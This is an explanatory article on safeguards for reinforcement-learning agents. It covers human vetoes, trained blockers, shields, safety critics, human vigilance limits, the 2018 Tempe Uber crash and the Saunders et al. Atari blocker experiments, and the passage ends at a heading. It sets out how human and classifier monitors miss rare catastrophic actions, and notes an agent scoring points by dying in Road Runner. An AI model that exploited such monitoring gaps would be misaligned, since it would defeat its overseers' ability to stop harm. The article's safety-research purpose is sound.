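# Trained blockers, human supervision and requests for feedback in reinforcement learning

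## Supervisors, blockers and requests for feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and driving systems. The program cannot at first predict the results of its decisions, so it can do serious damage while it learns. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that check its decisions before they take effect. One is a person who watches every decision and can veto it. Another is a classifier that learns from that person's vetoes and then takes over the job. A system can also handle familiar situations by itself and call the person only for unfamiliar ones.

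### Learning by trial and error

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a car, its own speed and position and those of everything nearby) and chooses an action, such as braking. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that expresses how well that step went. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats the policy and the value of a state as two central elements of the field, the value being the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

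$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

To find out which actions earn reward, the agent has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives this exploration as one reason why reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety. The problem is greatest for model-free agents, which adjust their policy from the rewards they have received and have no internal model for predicting consequences. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will avoid a harmful action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad reward.

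In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a car trained this way would have to run people over many times before it learned to avoid them, and that it would later forget. Once the car drives safely, its new experience contains no collisions, so it gradually forgets what it learned and has to hit people again to relearn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found such relapses even on toy problems.

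*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a theoretical result in the same direction: an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must "try everything" infinitely often. Such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach destruction, and for an agent in the real world, being unable to reach destruction means a huge loss of capacity. The proof assumes, roughly, that the environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever.

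The prior knowledge could come from a simulator or from human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues doubt that either is sufficient, because simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks and a policy that imitates a person can become unsafe wherever it deviates from what the person would do. They are more hopeful about agents that learn a model of the world from its safe regions, much as chemists know to avoid certain compounds that have never harmed anyone. That approach depends on the model being accurate in places the agent has not visited.

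### Catastrophic actions, and when someone can still avert them

A learning agent takes many poor actions, and it would have nothing to learn from if a supervisor blocked them all. Saunders and colleagues call an action "catastrophic" only if the supervisor deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian has acted catastrophically, while one that drives too slowly has only performed badly. The definition relies on the supervisor's judgement, so nobody has to list the catastrophes beforehand.

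Some catastrophes are locally avoidable, meaning that changing the last action still averts them. The standard example is a car creeping towards an obstacle, which can brake at the last second. A faster car may not be able to stop in time. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, which will hit it even under maximum braking. The mistake that mattered came much earlier, when the car was still some way off and nothing looked wrong. The car covers the last metre in about 0.045 seconds, less than half the 0.1 seconds that Saunders and colleagues take as the least time a person needs to process one observation.

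*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a control-theoretic definition of the fast car's predicament: a state is $k$-irrecoverable if the system is bound to enter an unsafe state within $k$ steps, whatever the controller does. A catastrophe is locally avoidable when the state before the final action is not yet irrecoverable. To prevent any other catastrophe, the supervisor has to veto the action that would take the agent into an irrecoverable state, possibly many steps before the accident. Stopping the fast car in time therefore requires the supervisor to understand how the situation will develop, whereas attention is enough to stop the slow one. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their 2017 experiments on Atari games, so their results provide little evidence about catastrophes that have to be prevented earlier.

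### One step under supervision

The veto comes after the agent chooses an action and before that action reaches the environment. Saunders and colleagues describe the step as follows.

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$.
2. The supervisor sees both $s$ and $a$ before the action takes effect.
3. If the action is not catastrophic, the supervisor lets it pass. The environment moves on and the agent receives the ordinary reward.
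4. If the action is catastrophic, the supervisor sends a safe substitute action $a^*$ to the environment, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward.

The substitute action prevents the harm, and the penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing the harmful one. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the scheme and illustrates it with a grid of squares, some of them lava pits. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −200 for falling into lava. When it tries to step into a pit, the supervisor passes no action to the environment, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no sign that a person intervened. The method works with any learning algorithm because the supervisor changes only the agent's inputs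 and outputs.

At each step, the system also logs the state, the proposed action and whether the supervisor blocked it. In a small world like the lava grid, a table of vetoes is enough. Once the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once, the table holds them all and the supervisor can "retire", as Abel and colleagues put it. A car's camera never delivers exactly the same image twice, so the engineer instead trains a classifier, the blocker, to reproduce the supervisor's decisions and generalise to cases the supervisor never saw. The engineer then tests the blocker on log entries held out of training. If it does well, it replaces the supervisor at step 2; otherwise the supervisor keeps watching and the log grows.

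A blocker must also supply substitute actions. It could learn these from the log too, but the simplest solution is for the supervisor to name one safe action in advance.

### Three arrangements and what each needs

Continuous human supervision requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene, a supervisor who recognises every catastrophic action in time, and a safe action to substitute at that moment. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders notes that the supervisor must also be able to veto any action that would harm or manipulate them, or interfere with the channel that carries the vetoes. He adds that safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it hard to spot a problem and react soon enough.

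The supervisor's knowledge of the task, however, can be rough. Suppose the supervisor can estimate the long-run value of every action to within an error of $\beta$, and vetoes any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest. The best action can be underestimated by at most $\beta$ and a rival overestimated by at most $\beta$, so the best action is never vetoed. By the same reasoning, Abel and colleagues show that every action more than $4\beta$ worse than the best is vetoed. Catastrophes are orders of magnitude worse than ordinary mistakes, so a supervisor with only a rough sense of value could stop them all, provided the roughness does not extend to the catastrophes themselves.

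A blocker that permanently replaces the human supervisor needs near-perfect reliability on actions that nobody has labelled. Testing it on the held-out log cannot establish this, because the log was recorded while the person was watching, and the agent reaches new states and tries new actions as it improves. Abel and colleagues list this distribution shift, the difference between the classifier's training data and its later inputs, among the open problems of their proposal. The blocker must also stay in place for as long as the agent runs, since an agent that explores or forgets may propose a catastrophic action at any time.

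The remaining arrangement uses the blocker in familiar situations and queries the supervisor in novel ones, where past labels do not settle whether an action is safe. The supervisor can rest while the situation is familiar, but safety then depends on the rule that decides when to ask. Saunders and colleagues require that this rule have no false negatives: for any new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is overseeing it. Needless queries are acceptable, although each one takes up the supervisor's time. In some environments, the system can block a suspicious action first and ask for a judgement later, so the person need not even be on standby. This would not work for a car on a motorway, which cannot suspend its next move while it waits for an answer.

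### Penalties, shields and safety critics

Several other safety methods resemble a blocker, and the literature sometimes combines them.

The simplest is a penalty in the reward with no veto. The agent carries out the harmful action and then receives a large negative number. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large this number has to be in a deterministic environment. In their setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses $C$ at every later step. Let $H^*$ be the greatest number of steps that can separate an irrecoverable state from the accident. An agent that takes an unsafe action can collect the highest reward for at most $H^*$ steps before the losses begin, whereas a safe agent can always collect at least the lowest reward for ever. The safe course is therefore better whenever

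$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The longer an accident can take to follow from its cause, the larger the penalty must be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it must exceed about 0.11 per step if accidents follow within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if they can take 100. This result describes the policy an agent would have after learning perfectly, and it does not limit accidents during learning. Thomas and colleagues say that model-free methods typically have to experience some violations before they learn to avoid them.

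Some methods use a trained classifier to penalize actions without blocking them. Lipton and colleagues train a "fear" model to predict imminent catastrophe and subtract its score from the agent's learning target. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which aims to reduce human monitoring, likewise penalizes actions that lead to irreversible states by giving them a reward just below the lowest ordinary one.

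A shield does stop the action, but it works from a rule that a person has written. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an engineer states in formal logic what must never happen and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out in advance which states the agent must avoid, including those from which the environment could later force a violation. If a car is heading towards a cliff, the shield slows it long before the edge. A shield can therefore handle catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, which a blocker can do only if its supervisor had the same foresight. The shield's guarantee is only as good as the model. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Writing rules also becomes impractical where accidents are diverse. A blocker is useful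 in those cases because it needs only examples, though it comes with no proof.

A safety critic is a value function for danger. It estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure at some later point, and it learns this from past failures rather than from vetoes. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs so that

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right],$$

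where $I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, a crash that is certain three steps from now gives the present action a score of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A classifier trained only on whether the current step is a failure would score it at zero.

The critic can then reject actions that score above a chosen threshold, just as a blocker does. Training it requires examples of accidents, which Srinivasan and colleagues collect in a practice environment where failure is tolerable. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposes a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, so that it errs towards caution.

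### Setting the threshold

A blocker usually gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops any action that scores above a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of catastrophic actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. The following example uses an invented log of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them catastrophic, to compare one blocker at three settings.

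| Threshold | Catastrophic actions let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions stopped | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 5 of 990 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 30 of 990 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 198 of 990 | 20% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 blocks three more catastrophic actions and 193 more harmless ones, and at 0.1 fewer than one block in twenty is justified. At a threshold of zero, the blocker would stop almost every action. This would be safe as long as the substitute actions were safe, but the agent would learn nothing. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn its task.

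Könighofer and colleagues show the same trade-off using a shield with an adjustable risk limit. Their simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind, and the shield allowed a collision risk of 0, 3 or 5% over the next 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. However, with a limit of zero, the drone took a longer route around a building and earned a lower final reward. Drones allowed a little risk learned faster than both the zero-risk drone and one with no shield.

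Moving the threshold helps only if the catastrophic action scores higher than most harmless ones. If an action resembles nothing in the supervisor's log, the blocker may score it 0.01, and a threshold low enough to stop it would stop almost everything else.

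## How reliably people catch rare dangerous actions

Engineers judge a blocker by how well it reproduces a person's vetoes, which makes the person the standard of safety. That standard is less reliable than it sounds, because people who watch for rare events begin to miss them within half an hour, and they miss a larger share when the events are rarer. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories where volunteers watched clock hands or flashing lights, so not all of it applies equally well to supervising an agent.

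### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on military crews, the observers missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps, which the participant had to report. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. So about one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal.

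Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A 30-minute break restored performance completely, and a telephone call did the same temporarily. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the recovery to the interruption, because urging people to be attentive had no effect. Telling participants how well they were doing also helped.

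How much detection declines during a watch depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that for stationary signals the decline was small and essentially complete after 35 minutes. Moving signals produced a larger decline, which he attributed to eye fatigue. He also complained that few of the studies had established how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began. Detection can decline much sooner when the signal is subtler. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which detection falls within three minutes. In it, 90% of images stay on screen for 800 milliseconds and 10% for 1,120, and participants respond only to the longer ones.

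A falling detection rate has more than one possible cause. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or may now want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the share of signals caught and $F$ the share of harmless events reported by mistake, then sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

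where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The criterion works like a blocker's threshold. In this invented example, the same drop in detection arises in both ways.

| Supervisor | Signals caught | Harmless events stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 90% | 5% |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 78% | 1.6% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 78% | 13% |

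Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a loss of sensitivity in most conditions, but note that later work disputes this finding, partly because false alarms are so rare in these experiments. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most recent studies only a stricter criterion and lapses of attention robustly predicted the decrement. This would be fairly good news for supervision, because instructions and rewards can shift a criterion. A developer can tell supervisors to veto whenever they are in doubt, although this doesn't help when their attention lapses.

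### Rare signals

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of signals when they are rarer. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to spot rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of such rows between 2% and 36%. When these rows were more common, participants caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. A looser criterion for reporting a target would increase both, although Klein and Feltmate describe the criterion as moving the other way. The studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* also show that accuracy rises with the number of signals in a given period.

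A stricter criterion is a sensible response to rarity if all mistakes cost the same. Let $p$ be the proportion of actions that are catastrophic, $C_m$ the cost of missing one and $C_f$ the cost of a needless veto. The supervisor minimises the expected cost by vetoing whenever

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{catastrophic})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_m}.$$

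If one action in 100 is catastrophic and a miss is as bad as a needless veto, the supervisor should intervene only when the evidence favours catastrophe by at least 99 to 1. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the supervisor should intervene even when the evidence favours "harmless" by 100 to 1. In the second case, a supervisor who drifts towards making as few mistakes as possible will require evidence 10,000 times stronger than they should.

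In reinforcement learning, the problem should get worse as training succeeds, because the agent proposes fewer catastrophic actions. The review chapter reports that people who first practise with frequent signals go on to detect more, even after the signals become rare. A developer might therefore partly remedy the problem by training supervisors on recordings with many catastrophic actions before they start work. The chapter also reports that a faster stream of harmless events lowers detection even when the proportion of signals stays the same, so supervisors may miss more when an agent acts several times a second.

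### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A driving system still under development controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system and the operator each did.

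The car was on its second loop of an established test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Smart Cities Dive reports that it recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not apply emergency braking, because Uber had designed it to rely on the operator. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

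The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator, it concluded, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off the car maker's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

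The operator was distracted for the whole trip, so this was not the vigilance decrement Mackworth measured. However, the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so one person's unusual carelessness does not explain the crash. The crash also casts doubt on the common practice of multiplying miss rates to estimate the safety of two layers. If a machine misses 1% of dangers and its supervisor misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 0.1% only if their failures are independent. A supervisor who has stopped looking because the machine is usually right misses far more than 10% of what the machine misses.

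### Too fast to veto

The timings in Tempe also show how early a veto has to come. At 45 mph, a car covers about 20 metres per second. With firm braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. When the system recognised the collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking could only have slowed the car. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the pedal has to start reacting almost three seconds before impact. The operator in Tempe took nearly a second to turn the wheel after looking up.

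Many agents act faster than a person can check their actions. Saunders and colleagues' minimum of 0.1 seconds per observation allows a person to check at most ten actions a second. If a machine chooses 30 actions a second, its supervisor can interrupt a movement that is going wrong but cannot approve each action before it takes effect. The problem disappears if the machine can wait for the person's answer, as a robot arm can when stopping in place is safe.

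Waiting also keeps a proposed action on the screen until the supervisor has judged it, and people miss lasting signals less often than brief ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. The psychologist Donald Broadbent, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals do not vanish.

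### The same person, a different veto

Even an attentive supervisor who sees the same failure twice may not intervene at the same moment. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 different manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames (a third of a second). For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). Every video ended in failure, so the test could measure disagreement about when to intervene but not about whether to.

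Such differences affect the agent because it learns from the interventions. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the robot receives a reward of +10 for completing its task and −1 for the step just before a person takes over. If the person takes over half a second earlier, the penalty applies to a different action. Near-identical actions can then lead to very different total rewards, and a method that learns only the average total misses the bad outcomes. Their method, GAINS, learns the whole range of possible totals for each action. During training, it samples several candidate actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes are least bad.

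On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials, a 44% improvement over RLIF, an earlier method that treats each intervention as a precise label. When the researchers replaced only the range of totals with a single average, success clearly fell. When they instead removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations during training. These results show that the method works, but not how much harm the inconsistency did. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train the same method twice, once with consistent interventions and once with inconsistent ones. Learning a range of totals could also help for other reasons, such as the rarity of the +10 reward.

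Inconsistent timing by the supervisor causes a similar difficulty for a blocker. Suppose a supervisor vetoes a robot's movement one second earlier on Tuesday than on Monday. At 30 frames a second, the supervisor has labelled about 30 frames both "harmless" and "catastrophic". These frames all lie close to the boundary that the blocker has to learn.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced human interventions with a program, citing fatigue, inconsistent response times and labour costs, though they measured none of these. A person demonstrates the task once, and the program guides the robot back whenever it strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path. On five of six tasks, the robot reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as with human interventions. Those interventions mostly rescued a robot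 that was stuck or wandering off, which happens often and is easy to define. The result doesn't show that a program could recognise a rare catastrophe that looks nothing like the demonstration.

### From radar screens to agents in training

The laboratory findings apply most directly to continuous supervision of a fast agent, where the supervisor also watches a rapid stream of mostly harmless events for a rare, brief exception. If anything, the supervisor's task is harder, because a catastrophic action may look ordinary until its consequences appear, while a double jump of a clock hand is obvious to anyone looking.

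Teichner notes, however, that performance tends to decline less over time on complex tasks than on simple ones. In some of the experiments in the review chapter, participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. They still missed signals throughout, so a busy supervisor's performance may hold steady but still be unreliable. In other experiments in the same chapter, extra complexity made the decline worse.

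People should catch dangerous actions most reliably when an agent makes few decisions and waits for an answer to each, because they can then take breaks instead of watching continuously. But the prevalence effect remains. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, the dangerous one is still rare, and Hemmerich and colleagues count missed threats at security screenings among the errors that lapses of attention cause. High stakes alone do not keep people alert either, as the radar observers and the Tempe operator showed.

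Catastrophic actions that the supervisor misses also enter the blocker's training data as harmless, unless someone notices the damage and corrects the label. If the supervisor misses 10% of catastrophic actions, a blocker that copied the supervisor exactly would miss the same 10% and still get a perfect score on the held-out log. Measuring the true miss rate requires a second set of labels from people who can replay each action and see what happened next. Labelling errors were already a problem in Road Runner, one of the Atari games on which Saunders and colleagues tested the first trained blockers.

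## The first trained blocker: three Atari games

For each of three Atari games, a person watched an agent learn for about four and a half hours and vetoed every move that would have caused what Saunders and colleagues had defined as a catastrophe. They then trained a classifier on those vetoes and used it to block such moves for the rest of the training. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where an agent can earn points by dying, an early version eventually failed almost completely, and a corrected version still allowed some deaths.

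### Earlier attempts

*Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, 2017), a poster from a few months earlier, outlined the plan and listed two problems, efficiency and robust generalisation. Both problems arose in the experiments.

Abel and colleagues had tested blocking on its own in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they penalised the paddle heavily for exceeding a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent played almost as well as a protected agent that could not break the limit, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse. The protected agent could never take a catastrophic action, so the test did not show whether a classifier could learn to provide the same protection.

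An earlier system had also used a trained classifier to guard a learning agent. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, taught a program to steer a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa. An instructor first drove the car, sometimes safely and sometimes deliberately on or beyond the edge of the road, and a network learned to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Whenever the network later classified a state as unsafe, a policy copied from human driving took over the steering until the car was safe again. This reduced accidents from 67 to 47 per 15,000 frames at the start of training, and from 44.5 to 23.3 late in training.

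Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent all accidents, whereas Hilleli and El-Yaniv wanted fewer. Their labels came from supervisors who judged the moves the Atari agent proposed, while the driving instructor's labels came from demonstrating danger before the agent began to learn. Saunders and colleagues cite the driving work and seem to have been the first to train a blocker on such live vetoes.

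### Three phases

The first phase began with an agent that had never played the game. The game ran slowly enough for the supervisor to judge every frame, which took an average of 0.8 seconds per frame in Pong. After four hours, the Pong log contained 120 catastrophic actions among about 20,000 frames, or one in 166.

Saunders and Sastry acted as the supervisors, and in Pong they let no catastrophe through, even though the pace and the rarity of the signals were close to those of Mackworth's clock. One likely reason is that a supervisor can see the paddle approaching the forbidden zone, whereas the clock's double jump came without warning. They had also defined the catastrophe themselves and knew what to look for, so their success doesn't show how well an ordinary supervisor would do. Even so, their labels in Road Runner contained mistakes.

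In the second phase, the researchers paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. The network received a colour image of the screen and the proposed action, and returned a score between 0 and 1. The agents in Pong and Road Runner received only a smaller greyscale image, so the blocker had more detail than the agent it supervised. The researchers chose a score threshold at which they expected the blocker to miss nothing, accepting that it would also block some actions needlessly.

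In the third phase, the game returned to its usual speed and the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours. The agent kept learning, but the blocker did not.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The researchers had to choose which events counted as catastrophes, because nobody is harmed when an Atari character dies. In Pong, the catastrophe is moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it is shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases, and the catastrophe is losing a life on Level 1. The bird usually loses a life by touching the coyote, but it can easily avoid this by running away.

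All three catastrophes are locally avoidable, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, often results from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides on the study, Evans says that preventing every death in some Atari games would require the agent to play very well from the start, so blocking would probably not work in those games. He suggests that supervisors could veto moves well before they become dangerous, which would allow for human error and might also give the blocker a simpler rule to learn.

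### Two ways to substitute an action

Saunders and colleagues did not train the blocker to imitate the supervisor's choice of substitute action. They used two simpler methods.

With fixed replacement, a person decides in advance which action replaces a blocked one. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, the agent kept its chosen movement but did not fire. This works when one action is safe in every situation where the blocker might intervene.

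Road Runner has no such action, because the safe direction depends on where the coyote is. The researchers therefore used action pruning, in which the agent receives a penalty for the blocked action and has to choose again while the game is paused. Suppose the blocker rejects actions that score above 0.5, and it scores "left" at 0.9, "right" at 0.7 and "jump" at 0.2. If the agent proposes "left" and then "right", it receives two penalties, and only "jump" reaches the game.

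If every action scores above the threshold, pruning them all would leave the agent with nothing to do, so the blocker allows the lowest-scoring one. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all above the threshold, it would allow the action scored 0.7 despite having classified it as catastrophic. Some of the remaining deaths in Road Runner could have happened this way, but the study does not separate them from deaths from actions the blocker failed to recognise as catastrophic.

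### Results in the three games

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Substitute action | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | Same movement without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on Level 1 | Agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

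Without any supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, an unsupervised agent died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The final blocker reduced that rate by a factor of 50, but this still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames, and these agents trained for tens of millions of frames.

Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, though it could have, because blocking changes the effect of the agent's chosen move. Their blocked agents improved faster than agents that were only penalised and earned much more reward overall. However, the reward figures seem to include the penalties, since the averages for Space Invaders fall far below zero and the game never deducts points. Part of the blocked agents' advantage may therefore come from fewer penalties rather than better play.

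An early draft of the paper, which Evans reproduces in his slides, reports that the blocker in Pong was too cautious. It stopped some safe moves, so the blocked agent finished with a slightly lower score than a penalised one. In Space Invaders, the ban on shooting barriers did not harm the agents' performance. It could have ruled out the useful tactic of shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it, but the agents did not appear to use this tactic anyway.

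### Penalties without blocking

To test whether the blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained a comparison agent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions for the first few hours, as before. After that, its catastrophic actions took effect, but it still received a penalty for each one.

Such an agent has to cause some catastrophes, but it could in principle stop after a few. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers made the penalty larger than the maximum reward the agent could earn in a whole game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agent's rate of catastrophes fell far below that of an unsupervised agent, but it did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. In Pong, the agent caused dozens of catastrophes over about 16 million frames.

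In Space Invaders, the total exceeded 100,000, but this result is weaker evidence against penalties. The learning algorithm, Double DQN, treated every reward as +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier could be no larger than the reward for hitting one invader. An agent could rationally accept many such penalties, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a large penalty would have achieved.

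Pong is more informative because its penalty was large enough that every catastrophe was a mistake. Even after the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it kept returning to it.

### Forgetting in Pong

Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations for these returns. The agent in Pong used A3C, an algorithm that picks actions at random according to probabilities set by its network, so even a well-trained agent might occasionally pick a catastrophic one. The network might also have forgotten what it had learned.

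They tested both explanations by counting the catastrophic actions the blocked agent attempted, which indicates how many catastrophes would have occurred with the blocker switched off. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action. To prevent forgetting, they set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network. The table gives the results for all four combinations, with standard errors in brackets.

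| How the agent chose actions | Network still learning | Network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 attempts per game (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

While the network was still learning, the rate of attempts was more than six times as high without randomness, whereas it should have been lower if chance draws were the main cause. Freezing the network reduced the rate from 0.012 to 0.003 in the random agent, and from 0.079 to zero in the agent that always took its most probable action. The second reduction is the stronger evidence, because the first is only a little over twice its standard error. Chance draws probably explain the remaining 0.003, which is about a quarter of the random agent's original rate.

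The network's probabilities also suggest forgetting. After the agent mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. The agent would almost never try the action at $10^{-9}$, but at 0.3 it would soon try it and receive another penalty, which would push the probability down again.

Lipton and colleagues explain why a large penalty does not prevent this. An agent that stores the value of every state in a table never forgets, because changing one entry does not affect the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on new experience can overwrite what it learned from old experience. Many agents learn from a buffer of recent experience. Once the examples of a catastrophe have left the buffer, nothing in the training data discourages the agent from repeating it, however large the penalty was.

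In Lipton and colleagues' toy game Adventure Seeker, an agent earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it steps over the edge. The agent quickly learned to turn back before the edge, but with further training it reverted to always moving towards it. Training the agent more often on stored catastrophes did not help. The researchers' fear model avoided the problem by keeping separate stores of dangerous and safe states and drawing half of its training examples from each.

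A blocker avoids forgetting more simply. In a 2018 conference abstract, Saunders and colleagues point out that the blocker does not change after it takes over, so new experience cannot overwrite what it has learned. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted about one catastrophic action per 100,000 frames. At that rate, a developer who then removed the blocker could expect about 100 catastrophes over the next ten million frames, and fewer only if the agent learned more from each actual penalty than from a blocked attempt.

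Given the zero in the table, a developer could eventually remove the blocker by stopping training and having the agent always take its most probable action. The developer would have to test this frozen agent first, because the action probabilities varied so much during learning that a network frozen at a bad moment might repeat the same catastrophe whenever the situation arose.

### Other agents under the same blocker

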